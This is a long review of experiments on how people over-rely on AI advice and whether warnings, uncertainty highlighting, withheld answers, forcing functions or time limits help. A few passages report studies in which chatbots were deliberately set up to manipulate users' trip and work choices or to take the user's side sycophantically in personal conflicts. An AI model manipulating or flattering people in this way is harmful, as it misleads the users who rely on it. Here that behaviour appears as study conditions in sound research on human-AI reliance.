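In *Engaging with AI*, Chen, Luo and Sra (2025) compared six additions to the same AI adviser. They showed 108 people 20 pairs of meals and asked which meal in each pair would better keep blood sugar stable in someone with type 2 diabetes. For each pair, people first chose alone, then saw the AI's choice, then saw or did something extra and could change their answer.

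In the published counts, the AI was right on 77.5% of the questions. On those questions, seeing the AI's choice raised people's accuracy from 71.3% to 79.5%. On the rest, seeing its choice lowered their accuracy from 41.8% to 26.3%. Overall accuracy rose from 64.6% to 67.5%, about ten points short of what people would have scored by always agreeing with the AI. They followed 79.5% of its right advice and 73.7% of its wrong advice, so they could barely tell the two apart.

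Chen and colleagues then tested discrimination by checking whether each addition widened that gap. They report the direction of each change and whether it was significant, but not the rates for right and wrong advice.

| Addition | Change in discrimination |
|---|---|
| Written explanation | Slight rise, not significant |
| Labelled picture of the foods | Slight rise, not significant |
| Confidence levels for the AI and the person | Significant rise |
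| Person enters both confidence levels | No clear change |
| Questions posed by the AI | Significant rise, contradicted later in the paper |
| Chart of past performance | Slight fall, not significant |

The confidence display has the most consistent support, since it also significantly improved accuracy. It showed people the AI's confidence alongside an estimate of their own chance of choosing correctly. A language model produced this estimate from their earlier choices, but its instructions also included the correct answer to the current question, which no real system would have. The estimate may therefore have partly revealed the answer.

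The AI asked people how parts of each meal would affect blood sugar. Its questions could expose an error that people could see for themselves, and one participant noticed that the AI kept mentioning pizza when there was none on the plate. But the paper contradicts itself about the questions' effect. According to one passage, they made people significantly more likely to follow right advice and less likely to follow wrong advice. According to a later one, people became worse at telling right advice from wrong but their accuracy improved, though the statistical test shows no significant change in accuracy (p = 0.302).

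The ratings are also unclear. In the paper's table, the score for ease and usefulness, which includes wanting to use the system frequently, is 5.3 out of 7 for the questions and 3.9 for the performance chart. But the text gives 3.9 as the score for the questions. The questions were therefore either among the best-liked additions or among the worst-liked, and the study doesn't show whether they make people less willing to use the system.

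The researchers attribute a fall in trust to reflective questions, but their comparison can't show that the questions caused it. In the "before" ratings, people rated AI tools they already used, so the change compares this meal adviser with AI in general, rather than the adviser with and without its questions. Each addition had only 18 users, enough to detect only very large effects. Where the table shows no effect, that is weak evidence that the addition doesn't work.

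### When a second look has nothing to find

In *Impacts of Cognitive Forcing and Need for Cognition* (Scientific Reports), Vejandla, Ray and colleagues (2026) studied decisions about the risk that a psychiatric patient would become violent. According to *AI Watchdog*, three forcing functions failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced into the decisions of 373 participants. They failed particularly among people with a low need for cognition. Buçinca and colleagues had hoped that stricter interventions might help this group.

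Finding no benefit doesn't prove that there was none, but there is good reason to expect difficulty here because the AI's advice is hard to check. Someone who looks again at a plate can see the rice that the AI missed, but someone who rereads a case file can't confirm at the time whether a patient will become violent. Bias is even harder to spot, because it is often a pattern across many cases. An AI might rate one group of patients as more dangerous than another with the same histories, yet each recommendation could look reasonable by itself. Thinking longer about a single patient would not reveal the pattern, and might give people time to find reasons to agree with the AI.

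For such a task, a prompt would have to supply the missing comparison, for instance by showing how the AI rates the same case with the patient's group changed. This would add evidence, as the assumptions prompt may have done, but it is a proposal rather than a finding.

The *AI Watchdog* experiment offers some support for pointing out a problem rather than also making people respond to it. Its 150 participants planned a trip and prepared a work presentation with a chatbot that sometimes tried to manipulate them. Participants who got no warning followed 71.7% of the manipulative recommendations. A warning at the moment of manipulation cut this to 53.7%. When people also had to write a response to the warning, they followed 63.0%, which was not significantly different from either figure. Each group had only 30 people, so the written response could have helped or hurt somewhat without the researchers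 detecting it. They also counted only manipulative recommendations, so the results don't show whether the warnings made people reject good suggestions too.

Expertise should also matter, because people can only check for a flaw if they know what to compare the advice with, but these experiments barely test this. Chen and colleagues excluded people with medical expertise in diabetes, and self-rated familiarity with the condition made no significant difference among the remaining participants. With the confidence display, familiar users scored 77.9% and unfamiliar users 71.8%, but the groups had only seven and eleven people. A dietitian who has to explain how a meal will affect blood sugar can compare the AI's choice with a worked-out answer, while many of these participants may have had only a guess.

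## Disclaimers, highlighted uncertainty and withheld answers in chatbot advice

Prompts and forced waits make people do something extra before they accept advice. A chatbot's designer can instead change the answer itself, by adding a warning, marking the doubtful words, or leaving out the conclusion so that the reader has to work it out. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025) compared these three changes with ordinary chatbot advice. Each reduced over-reliance in at least some conditions, and the one-line warning, which takes almost no effort to add, did best on one of the two tasks. The evidence for the warning's advantage is weak, though, and other experiments have mostly found that warnings don't change what people do.

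### The tasks and the three changes

The researchers recruited 400 online workers in the United States and gave each of them four questions. Two were difficult logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test. For the other two, participants estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in a photographed jar. Participants earned $1.28 plus up to 26 cents for accurate answers.

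In one of the logic questions, participants read a short argument that a theory must be wrong because it predicted a neutron star at the site of a supernova seen in 1987, and astronomers had found none. They had to pick which of five statements would most strengthen the argument. The correct answer was that sensitive instruments had detected neutron stars much farther away, which makes it unlikely that astronomers had missed one at this site.

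People first answered alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers had prepared right and wrong advice for every logic question and drew the two at equal rates, so the AI's accuracy of about 50% reflects the design and not the model's ability. Each group of about 100 people saw the advice in a different form:

- Control: a recommended answer with an argument or calculation supporting it.
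- Disclaimer: the same text, followed by "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem" and a note that the chatbot might not know the full context.
- Highlighting: the same text, with red or pink shading on words that the model had given a low probability as it wrote them (below about 37% for red and 61% for pink).
- Withheld answer: an argument that pointed to one option without naming it or, for the jars, every step of the calculation except the last.

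Everyone, including the control group, had to answer before seeing the advice, which is itself a forcing function. The experiment therefore measures what each change adds to an AI-after design. The effects could be quite different in a chatbot where people ask before thinking through the question themselves.

### Counting good and bad reliance

Bo and colleagues excluded every case in which a person's first answer already matched the advice, because nobody can tell whether that person relied on the AI. That left 87% of the logic answers. They then calculated three measures adapted from *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023).

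Suppose a group disagrees with the AI 100 times when its advice is right and 100 times when it is wrong. People switch to the right advice 66 times, so their relative reliance on the AI is 0.66. They switch to the wrong advice 56 times and keep their own answer 44 times, so their relative self-reliance is 0.44. The appropriate reliance ratio is the rate of following right advice divided by the rate of following wrong advice, here 0.66 ÷ 0.56, or about 1.2. A ratio of 1 means that people follow right and wrong advice equally often.

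The ratio can mislead. Someone who follows 10% of right advice and 5% of wrong advice scores 2.0, which sounds excellent, but rejects 90% of the right advice. The difference between the two rates is a safer measure of how well people tell right advice from wrong, and in the worked example it is 10 points.

### Results on the logic questions

The worked example uses the control group's rates on the LSAT questions. In the table, an asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from that group. The last row can be derived from the first two.

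| | Control | Disclaimer | Highlighting | Withheld answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative reliance on the model | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Relative self-reliance | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.62* | 0.63* |
| Appropriate reliance ratio | 1.17 | 1.62* | 1.35 | 1.54 |
| Right advice followed minus wrong advice followed | 10 points | 27 points | 14 points | 21 points |

Highlighting uncertainty and withholding the answer both made people reject more wrong advice. Both also seem to have made people reject more correct advice, though this increase was not statistically significant for either method. Highlighting uncertainty increased both kinds of rejection by similar amounts, so most of its effect was to make people rely less on the AI whether it was right or wrong.

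The disclaimer was the only change that significantly improved the ratio, and the only one with which people used right advice more and wrong advice less. If both effects are real, the disclaimer would improve decisions however accurate the AI was. But the increase in use of right advice, from 0.66 to 0.71, could easily be due to chance (p = 0.2). The result for the ratio (p = 0.04) would not be significant after a standard correction for testing three interventions against the same control. It also comes from only two questions, so a quirk of either could have produced it.

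No intervention significantly changed the accuracy of people's final answers compared with the control. Across all groups, people got 36.0% of the logic questions right alone and 46.1% with advice. They would have reached 62.1% if they had always chosen their own answer or the advice, whichever was right. With about 200 answers in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of around 14 points or more, so a moderate benefit or harm remains possible.

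### When the AI is right more often

The break-even formula also works here if applied to disagreements. Highlighting raised self-reliance by 18 points and lowered reliance on right advice by 14, so it breaks even when the advice is right in 18 ÷ 32, or about 0.56, of disagreements. For withheld answers, the figure is 19 ÷ 27, or about 0.70.

The experiment's published totals imply that the advice was right in about 30% of the disagreements on logic questions, well below both shares. (An even split between right and wrong advice should have produced a figure nearer 40%, so the totals are not quite consistent.) The experiment therefore favoured any change that made people more sceptical.

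Even so, 0.56 and 0.70 overstate how much the interventions helped accuracy, because of how Bo and colleagues counted self-reliance. If someone answers E on the supernova question, the AI wrongly recommends C and the person sticks with E, this counts as a success, although E is wrong too. The researchers did this on purpose, reasoning that switching between two wrong answers gains nothing and that people may at least learn something by thinking for themselves.

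Schemmer and colleagues count self-reliance only when the person's first answer was right. This requirement made no difference in their experiment, which asked people whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, because anyone who disagrees with wrong advice on a two-option question must be right. With five options, a person and an AI can disagree and both be wrong.

A rough correction starts from people's first answers to the logic questions, which were right 36% of the time. If an intervention made people equally likely to resist wrong advice whether or not their first answer was right, withholding the answer would save 0.36 × 19, or 6.8, correct answers per 100 pieces of wrong advice. It would lose 0.64 × 8, or 5.1, per 100 pieces of right advice, because the other 64% of first answers needed correcting. The break-even AI accuracy is then 6.8 ÷ 11.9, or about 57%. For highlighting, the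 same calculation gives about 42%. At these points, right advice would make up roughly 0.50 and 0.36 of disagreements, well below the original 0.70 and 0.56.

The losses used in these calculations are uncertain, and if the true loss were zero there would be no break-even point. But if the estimates are roughly right, highlighting uncertainty would have lowered accuracy even with an AI that was right half the time, and withholding answers would lower it with any chatbot good enough to be worth consulting on such questions.

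### Counting beans

People can partly follow advice when estimating a number, so Bo and colleagues used the weight of advice, which is the distance a person moves towards the AI's number divided by the distance between that number and their first guess. Someone who guesses 300, sees 500 and settles on 400 has a weight of 0.5. Advice is good here if using it would bring the person's estimate closer to the truth, so the same number can be good advice for one person and bad for another.

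The table shows the results under three definitions of following advice. The first number in each cell is relative reliance on good advice, and the second is relative self-reliance when the advice was bad.

| Counts as following | Control | Disclaimer | Highlighting | Withheld answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any move towards the advice (over 0.01) | 0.91 / 0.15 | 0.91 / 0.22 | 0.93 / 0.23 | 0.67 / 0.43 |
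| More than halfway (over 0.5) | 0.80 / 0.39 | 0.74 / 0.47 | 0.80 / 0.42 | 0.45 / 0.55 |
| Almost all the way (over 0.99) | 0.47 / 0.68 | 0.39 / 0.79 | 0.30 / 0.77 | 0.34 / 0.67 |

Withholding the last step had by far the largest effect. At the lowest threshold, use of good advice fell from 0.91 to 0.67, and self-reliance rose from 0.15 to 0.43. Both changes were significant. People were ignoring the AI more and choosing hardly any better. At the middle threshold they followed 45% of the good advice and 45% of the bad, which is no discrimination at all. (The researchers report the fall from 0.80 to 0.45 as non-significant, with p = 0.17. That is hard to reconcile with the smaller fall from 0.91 to 0.67, for which they give p < 0.001, so one of the figures may be a misprint.)

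Some people who appeared to reject the advice had probably miscalculated. To use the advice, people had to divide the volume of the jar by the volume of one chickpea, and some moved away from the AI's number or overshot it. The data do not clearly distinguish people who tried to follow the advice but made a mistake from people who ignored it.

Highlighting uncertainty made people more hesitant. Use of good advice fell significantly at the highest threshold, from 0.47 to 0.30, but did not fall at the lowest. People still moved towards the AI's number but stopped short of it. The disclaimer significantly raised self-reliance at the highest threshold, but the advantage it had shown on the ratio in the logic questions did not recur under any definition.

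Overall, advice did not reduce people's average error. They were off by an average of 45.7% before seeing it and 47.0% afterwards, with no significant difference between groups. Picking the more accurate of the two numbers each time would have reduced the average error to 29.0%.

People had little chance of making that choice well. For a jar that held 403 chickpeas, one version of the advice gave an estimate of 887, based on an assumed height of 12 cm and width of 7 cm. A careful reader might notice that the calculation ignored the air between the chickpeas, but correcting for this would still leave the estimate far too high because the assumed dimensions were also wrong. The photograph had no scale, so readers could not measure the jar themselves.

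### Time, ratings and confidence

Bo and colleagues divided the time people spent on a question with advice by the time they had spent on it alone. Withholding the answer nearly doubled this ratio on the jars. Highlighting also increased it significantly, but the disclaimer barely changed it. The group that spent longest on the advice was not the one that used it best. When the answer was withheld, people spent much of the extra time working out a number that the control group could read.

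After the last question, participants rated the advice from 1 to 7 on three statements. All three interventions significantly lowered ratings of helpfulness, including the disclaimer, which changed only the closing line. Highlighting also lowered ratings of how accurate the advice was and how much confidence it gave people. Average ratings stayed positive in every group, so these drops at most suggest that people would be less willing to use the chatbot. People who used chatbots more often in daily life rated the advice more highly but didn't follow it more.

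The researchers also asked people how sure they were of each answer before and after the advice. On the logic questions, confidence rose more after a wrong decision about whether to follow the AI than after a right one. Within the individual groups, this pattern was significant only with highlighting. That is a bad sign for a display meant to help people recognize when to doubt the AI. People who weigh the red words and go ahead anyway may feel they have already checked the answer.

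With the disclaimer, people who switched to the AI's answer on a logic question gained less confidence when that answer was wrong than when it was right. On the jar task, withholding the answer was the only change under which confidence rose more when people were right about whether to rely on the AI than when they were wrong. Both results are encouraging, because someone who remains unsure may still ask for a second opinion, but neither appeared on both tasks.

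### Why the plainest change did best

The cost-benefit account, in which people check advice when checking takes little effort, is a reasonable explanation for the difference between the tasks. Participants were not supposed to consult outside sources, so on the LSAT questions they could verify the advice only by rereading the passage, which contained everything they needed to judge the argument. The jar task gave them nothing to reread. The disclaimer also left the advice as easy to use as before, so people who judged it to be right could still take it.

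Withholding the answer made both right and wrong advice harder to use. The extra work was small on the logic questions, because readers could match the argument to one of five options. The jar task required a calculation for a few cents, and many people evidently didn't bother.

Highlighting should have had an advantage over the other two, since only it adds information about the particular answer. But the highlights are based on word probabilities, which don't reliably show whether a claim is correct. A model gives a word a low probability whenever several other words would have fitted, even if the sentence is sound. It can also give a high probability to every word of a fluent argument for the wrong option. Bo and colleagues did not tell participants how they had chosen the highlighted words, and most people would take red as a sign that the claim was doubtful.

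Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, found that similar highlighting can instead make people agree with the AI more. Their 192 participants answered eight hard medical questions with help from a language model that was right on four of them. Participants saw the advice with the question and could follow links or search the web before deciding. Shading uncertain words raised agreement from 67.4% to 73.0%.

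Agreement with the AI rose by about 6 points both when it was right (from 82.7% to 88.6%) and when it was wrong (from 51.7% to 57.3%). Participants did not get better at telling right AI answers from wrong ones, and their accuracy did not improve. Highlighting therefore reduced reliance in one experiment and increased it in the other, with no clear gain in either. The increase may be because a few red words make the unmarked text look verified. It may also matter whether people answer before seeing the AI's response, since only those who have already committed to an answer can treat red words as a reason to keep it.

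The same experiment included a diagram that broke the AI's answer into separate claims, each with its own uncertainty score. People who saw it searched the web on about 25% of questions, compared with 34% for people who saw no uncertainty information. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram let them judge the answer without looking elsewhere. That saves time if the scores are reliable. But language models are often overconfident when they are wrong, and a web search gives people evidence that doesn't come from the model.

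### Would a fixed disclaimer keep working?

People in the disclaimer group saw the warning four times in about ten minutes, whereas a regular chatbot user might see it thousands of times. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that people learn to ignore alarms that are usually unfounded, and expect disclaimers to work best for new or occasional users. *Safety Nudges* (2026) calls for longer trials of chatbot warnings, noting that security researchers have documented people paying less attention to computer warnings as they are repeated.

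Other tests give little reason to expect warnings to have much effect even at first. In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, a randomised trial, 186 medical students diagnosed three written cases and then read feedback, attributed to ChatGPT, that argued for a different diagnosis. Some of them also saw a prominent warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of research on how people handle chatbot errors, reports that the warning did not change how students responded to the advice. However, the researchers had deliberately made every case ambiguous, so there was no clear mistake to find. The trial shows that the warning didn't make students more resistant to advice in general, but it didn't test whether a warning could help them catch an error.

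In the largest test, *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to take the user's side. Some saw a banner above the chat throughout, warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. These people trusted the chatbot less and were less inclined to use it again, by about 0.15 standard deviations. But they were about as convinced that they were right as people who saw no banner, and no more willing to repair the conflict. The margins of error allow for a small benefit, of at most about 0.2 standard deviations.

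This is close to the worst combination for a designer, because people are slightly less willing to use the system and there is no detectable reduction in the AI's influence. The result may not carry over to factual questions, because people can look for mistakes in a factual answer but have no specific passage to check in a sympathetic account of their own side of a quarrel.

Blanchard and colleagues conclude from their review that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they examined, and that more specific information about where an AI tends to fail looks more promising. A disclaimer attached to every answer doesn't help users tell which answers are wrong. Users who follow it have to check everything, which takes up much of the time the chatbot was supposed to save, and they will reasonably stop if most checks find no errors. Bo and colleagues suggest showing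 the warning only where errors are especially likely. The warning would then be informative about a particular answer, provided that the system could identify where it was likely to be wrong better than the highlighted words did.

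## Deciding first when time is short: the alien-medicine experiments

In an emergency department or at a passport desk, speed can matter nearly as much as accuracy. The experiments described so far give a poor idea of how much time an intervention adds, because Buçinca and colleagues did not publish how long people took with each design, and Bo and colleagues compared only relative times. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, timed every answer, with and without a clock on the screen. With the clock, people who had to decide before seeing the AI's advice took 14 to 17 seconds longer per decision. Their accuracy was slightly higher, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

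### The puzzles and the clocks

Participants played a doctor prescribing for sick aliens. Each alien had a list of symptoms and a "treatment plan", a set of rules leading from symptoms to medicines. For example, one alien had thirst, vomiting, bloating, a migraine and brain fog. In its plan, brain fog led to low blood pressure, and low blood pressure together with migraine, thirst and bloating led to tranquillisers. Vitamins would also have worked, but they counted as second best because they matched fewer symptoms.

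The best medicine scored 1, a second-best one 0.5 and a wrong one 0. The simulated AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time, for an average score of 0.70. It also gave a reason that people could check against the rules. The researchers counted it as over-reliance when someone matched a recommendation that was wrong or second best, so a person who over-relied on a second-best recommendation still earned half a point.

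Some people had no AI, some had AI-before and some had AI-after. A mixed group got one of these three at random for each puzzle. People in the timed conditions saw two timers. One counted down to the end of the shift, and the other counted down a suggested 60 seconds per alien and turned red at zero. People with AI-after had another 20 seconds to reconsider. Everyone could keep working on an alien after its time ran out. People without timers were also under some time pressure, because they too had to treat as many aliens as they could in a fixed shift.

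In the first experiment, 159 people worked four five-minute shifts, with the timers on in every other shift. In the second, 316 people each worked one 20-minute shift, either with timers throughout or without them.

### What the two experiments found

Each cell gives the average score, the seconds per puzzle and the over-reliance rate.

| | Experiment 1, no timers | Experiment 1, timers | Experiment 2, no timers | Experiment 2, timers |
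|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.58 / 63 / – | 0.59 / 41 / – | 0.66 / 86 / – | 0.51 / 44 / – |
| AI-before | 0.74 / 48 / 0.51 | 0.72 / 39 / 0.56 | 0.77 / 76 / 0.41 | 0.74 / 41 / 0.59 |
| AI-after | 0.75 / 65 / 0.37 | 0.75 / 56 / 0.42 | 0.79 / 79 / 0.36 | 0.76 / 55 / 0.44 |
| Mixed | 0.70 / 61 / 0.59 | 0.65 / 44 / 0.65 | 0.73 / 76 / 0.50 | 0.73 / 54 / 0.44 |

With timers, people in both experiments were significantly faster with AI-before than with AI-after, and accuracy did not differ significantly. In the first experiment, people with AI-before scored 0.72 in 39 seconds and over-relied 56% of the time, while people with AI-after scored 0.75 in 56 seconds and over-relied 42% of the time. That difference in over-reliance was not clearly significant, but in the second experiment over-reliance was significantly higher with AI-before (p = 0.04).

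The effects of the timers differed between the two experiments. Timers did not significantly change over-reliance with AI-before in the first experiment, but they raised it from 41% to 59% in the second. Without timers, AI-before was 17 seconds faster than AI-after in the first experiment and only three seconds faster in the second, a difference that could be due to chance. The mixed group, which did worst with timers in the first experiment, was about as accurate as the others in the second and over-relied no more than people with AI-after.

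Swaroop and colleagues have a good explanation for the first two disagreements. People who had worked against the timers kept hurrying after the timers disappeared, so the untimed shifts in the first experiment included many people who were already rushing. The second experiment is therefore the better test of time pressure. Their explanation doesn't cover the mixed group's results, which might be due to chance because each AI group had only about 46 people.

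In the first experiment, over-reliance fell by 14 points but the score rose by only 0.03. A fall of that size could not have raised the score much. The AI recommended something other than the best medicine on 40% of puzzles, so participants copied about 5.6 fewer of these recommendations per 100 puzzles. If half of those were wrong medicines and half were second best, replacing every one with the best medicine would raise the average score by only 0.042.

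### What the extra seconds buy

If there are always more patients waiting, a doctor earns considerably more accuracy points per hour with AI-before than with AI-after. At 39 seconds per alien, someone with AI-before treats about 92 aliens an hour and earns about 66 points. At 56 seconds per alien, someone with AI-after treats about 64 and earns about 48 points. In the second experiment, the hourly totals are about 65 points with AI-before and 50 with AI-after.

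If the number of patients is fixed, it makes more sense to compare the extra time spent on each patient with the improvement in the score. In the first experiment, 17 more seconds per patient raised the score by 0.03 points, or roughly nine and a half minutes for each full point gained. In the second, the figure was nearly 12 minutes. A full point is the difference between a wrong medicine and the best one. That would be little time to spend if a wrong medicine could kill the patient, but a lot for most everyday decisions.

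But the extra time may not improve accuracy at all, because the difference in accuracy was not significant. Judging by the standard errors in the first experiment, the true effect of AI-after could plausibly be anything from a loss of about 0.03 to a gain of about 0.09. At the top of that range, gaining a full point would take a little over three extra minutes.

The hourly figure also rewards haste, which is a serious weakness. Someone who accepted every recommendation unread, at five seconds each, would earn about 504 points an hour, so by this measure it would be best to have no human reviewer. The figure also counts mistakes only as unearned points. People with AI-before missed about 26 points an hour and people with AI-after about 16. If missing a point did about 1.9 times as much harm as earning one did good, the two designs would score equally.

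It is fairer to judge reviewers by how much they add to an AI that would score 0.70 by itself. In the first experiment, people with AI-before added 0.02 in 39 seconds, or about 32 minutes per point. People with AI-after added 0.05 in 56 seconds, or about 19 minutes per point. So deciding first looks like the better use of a reviewer's time, even though it looks much worse by the hour. This comparison depends on the same uncertain difference in accuracy, so it is more a reason to doubt the hourly figure than to adopt AI-after.

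### Why a clock raises over-reliance

Swaroop and colleagues attribute the effect of time pressure to anchoring, the tendency to start from the first answer one sees and adjust too little from there. Adjusting takes effort, so people in a hurry stop sooner, and with AI-before the answer they start from is the AI's.

*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) summarises two other experiments, which suggest that people who are short of time tend to stay with whatever came first, whether that was the AI's advice or their own decision. Rastogi and colleagues showed people an AI's prediction at the start of a task, and those with more time moved further away from wrong predictions. Cao and colleagues showed the advice after people had made a first decision, and those with more time were more likely to accept it. With AI-after, time pressure may therefore make people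 less likely to follow wrong advice, but also less likely to correct their own mistakes.

Relying on the AI can also be a sensible response to being rushed. In the second alien experiment, people without AI (only about 20 per group) scored 0.66 without timers and 0.51 with them, while the AI's average stayed at 0.70. *The PERFORM Study* found a similar pattern on obstetrics and gynaecology questions, where time limits cut trainee doctors' accuracy from 73.2% to 49.6% but language models' accuracy only from 76.9% to 67.5%. When time pressure hurts people's own answers more than the AI's, they have good reason to follow the AI more. If they can't tell which advice is wrong, they will also follow more wrong advice.

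It also matters whether the time limit applies to viewing the evidence or to answering. In Hua, Hancock and Carragher's *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (2025), 129 members of the public judged whether two photographs showed the same person. The photographs disappeared after two, five or ten seconds, but people had unlimited time to answer, first alone and then with a verdict from an AI that was right 92.3% of the time. They changed their answers on 17.7% of trials after a two-second look and on 14.8% after ten seconds. Their first answers were less accurate after the shorter look, so they were more likely to disagree with the AI and had more to gain by switching.

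Although these people answered first, their accuracy still fell after they saw a wrong verdict from the AI, whatever the viewing time. The fall was not significantly larger when people had less time to look, but the AI made only two errors at each viewing time, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference. People also rejected a lot of correct advice. Even with ten seconds to look, their final accuracy was 79.8%, about 12 points lower than if they had always agreed with the AI.

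More time doesn't necessarily help, either. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people with more at stake spent longer deciding but tended to follow wrong advice more often.

### People who over-rely by habit

Some participants over-relied on the AI much more than others. In both alien experiments, Swaroop and colleagues could predict who would over-rely more in the second half of each experiment from their behaviour in the first. The half of participants who over-relied less scored higher than the AI alone, while the other half did no better than the AI in most comparisons.

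The two halves also responded differently to deciding first. Among people in the mixed group who were under time pressure, habitual over-reliers scored 55% on hard puzzles with AI-before and 70% with AI-after. The others were about equally accurate with either, but faster with AI-before. This suggests that requiring everyone to answer first would waste the time of people who already check the advice. But the analysis was exploratory and included only about 23 over-reliers, who each saw perhaps three or four hard puzzles with each kind of advice, so the 15-point difference needs to be confirmed in a larger test.

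In a 2025 follow-up with the same kind of puzzles, Swaroop and colleagues found that over-reliers felt less pressure, reported less effort and had a lower need for cognition than other participants. When both groups had AI-before, over-reliers took about 26 seconds per puzzle and the others about 46. They therefore don't seem to have over-relied out of panic. They may have felt less rushed because accepting the AI's answers saved them time, or they may have cared less about the task. Two deliberately wrong suggestions were enough to identify over-reliers with 92% accuracy, which makes it practical to slow down only the people who need it.

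### The scarcity effect

Showing advice less often seems an easy way to save time and reduce over-reliance, but people may then follow each piece of advice more readily. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, called this the scarcity effect. For each of 50 criminal defendants, their 1,096 online participants estimated the risk that the defendant would break the terms of pretrial release. Participants first answered alone, then some saw an algorithm's estimate for every case and others saw it for only some cases.

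Among people who saw the algorithm's estimate at random times, those who saw it less often were more likely to adopt it (a correlation of −0.23). When the estimate was shown and differed from their first answer, people in the random-timing group adopted it 68% of the time, compared with 31% for people who always saw it. The random-timing group saw it in only about a third of cases, so they adopted it in roughly 23% of all cases where their first answer differed from it. Cutting the advice by two-thirds therefore reduced its use by only about a quarter. Noti and Chen suspect that people get used to constant advice and see rare advice as more valuable, but their experiment did not test this, and other differences between the groups may have contributed.

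The alien experiments give partial support. Without timers, people in the mixed group over-relied on AI-before advice significantly more than people who always had it, and they answered faster (60 seconds versus 76). With timers, the groups did not differ significantly. The researchers concluded that time pressure had already raised over-reliance and that scarcity added nothing. Another possibility is that people welcome a ready answer just after solving a puzzle unaided, and that a timer makes everyone welcome one.

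### Professionals against the clock

None of the people in the alien-medicine experiments were doctors. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, tested 28 professionals who work with pathology samples, most of them with more than 15 years' experience. The participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each session, half of the images had a ten-second time limit. The study did not test AI-after or any other intervention, but it shows how time pressure affects trained people who see the advice immediately.

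The professionals relied on the AI more when they were short of time. On a scale from 0 (ignoring its estimate) to 1 (adopting it), their average reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54, a small but significant change. More experienced people relied on it less.

To measure automation bias, the researchers used a threshold of 25% tumour cells, which matters for genetic testing. They counted cases in which a professional's estimate was on the correct side of the threshold without AI but moved to the wrong side when the AI gave a wrong estimate. This happened in 19 of 280 judgements (about 7%) both with and without the countdown. In these cases, the professionals' estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues interpret this as more severe automation bias, but with 19 cases in each condition and widely scattered errors, the difference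 could easily be due to chance. Some people may also have changed their estimates simply because two weeks had passed.

The AI still made the professionals' estimates more accurate, reducing their average error from 15.3 points to 12.2 with the countdown and from 13.6 to 11.7 without it. An intervention that made them ignore the AI under pressure would probably have done harm. At the 25% threshold, however, the AI led to 38 new errors and only 29 corrections, so whether it helped overall depends on whether a laboratory cares about the percentage itself or about which side of the threshold it falls on.

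Experts may work faster with an AI even when they have no time limit. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, AI support cut radiologists' average reading time from 21 seconds to 13. They raised fewer false alarms, but their sensitivity, the share of cancers they caught, fell by 7%. Requiring them to read the image before seeing the AI's advice would take up some of the time saved.

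Showing AI advice late does not have to slow people down if they can answer before it appears. Mastrianni and colleagues had 35 trauma doctors and other clinicians listen to accounts of injured children and decide whether each child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. They had a countdown set to the length of the recording plus 30 seconds. In some cases, a display summarised the findings and, at the end, added the AI's recommendations, 75% of which were correct. People were more accurate with this display than with no AI, and took no longer.

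The recommendations themselves may explain little of the improvement. In 103 of the 306 decisions with a correct recommendation, people had answered and moved on before it appeared. In the other 203, they switched from a wrong answer to the right one only 15 times, and in 51 they kept a wrong answer they had already chosen. Final answers chosen before the recommendations appeared were right 64% of the time, compared with 56% for early answers with no AI, so part of the improvement must have come from something else, possibly chance. The late recommendations added no measurable time to these clinicians' decisions, but the clinicians never saw a third of the correct ones.

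## Radiologists who must read the image before seeing the AI's findings

Most of the evidence on showing AI advice only after a person's first answer comes from members of the public solving unfamiliar problems. Experts have better first answers and more reason to trust them, so making them answer first might protect them from the AI's errors or leave the AI with hardly any influence. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) compared the two orders with 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who read the X-ray first followed slightly less of the AI's advice, both right and wrong, and found the AI useful about half as often.

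### Nineteen radiologists and forty X-rays

The radiologists worked for Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each read 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 possible abnormalities, or findings, were present in each. The company was considering an AI for this job. The AI gave every finding a confidence score and flagged those scoring 60% or more. Eleven radiologists saw the AI's output with the X-ray. The other eight entered their own answers first, then clicked a button to reveal the AI's output and could change their answers.

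The researchers counted a finding as present if at least half of 10 to 13 earlier readers had reported it. The two table rows marked with an asterisk cover only the findings on which the researchers expected radiologists to disagree least.

| | AI-before | AI-after | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer matched the AI | 91% | 89% | – |
| Reported a finding the AI had flagged | 71% | 65% | – |
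| Reported a finding the AI had not flagged | 7% | 8% | – |
| Accuracy | 91% | 90% | 94% |
| Share of real findings missed | 16% | 17% | 18% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right* | 96% | 94% | – |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong* | 62% | 66% | – |

Overall accuracy is a poor measure here because only about 7% of the findings were present. A radiologist who reported nothing would have scored about 93%, better than either group.

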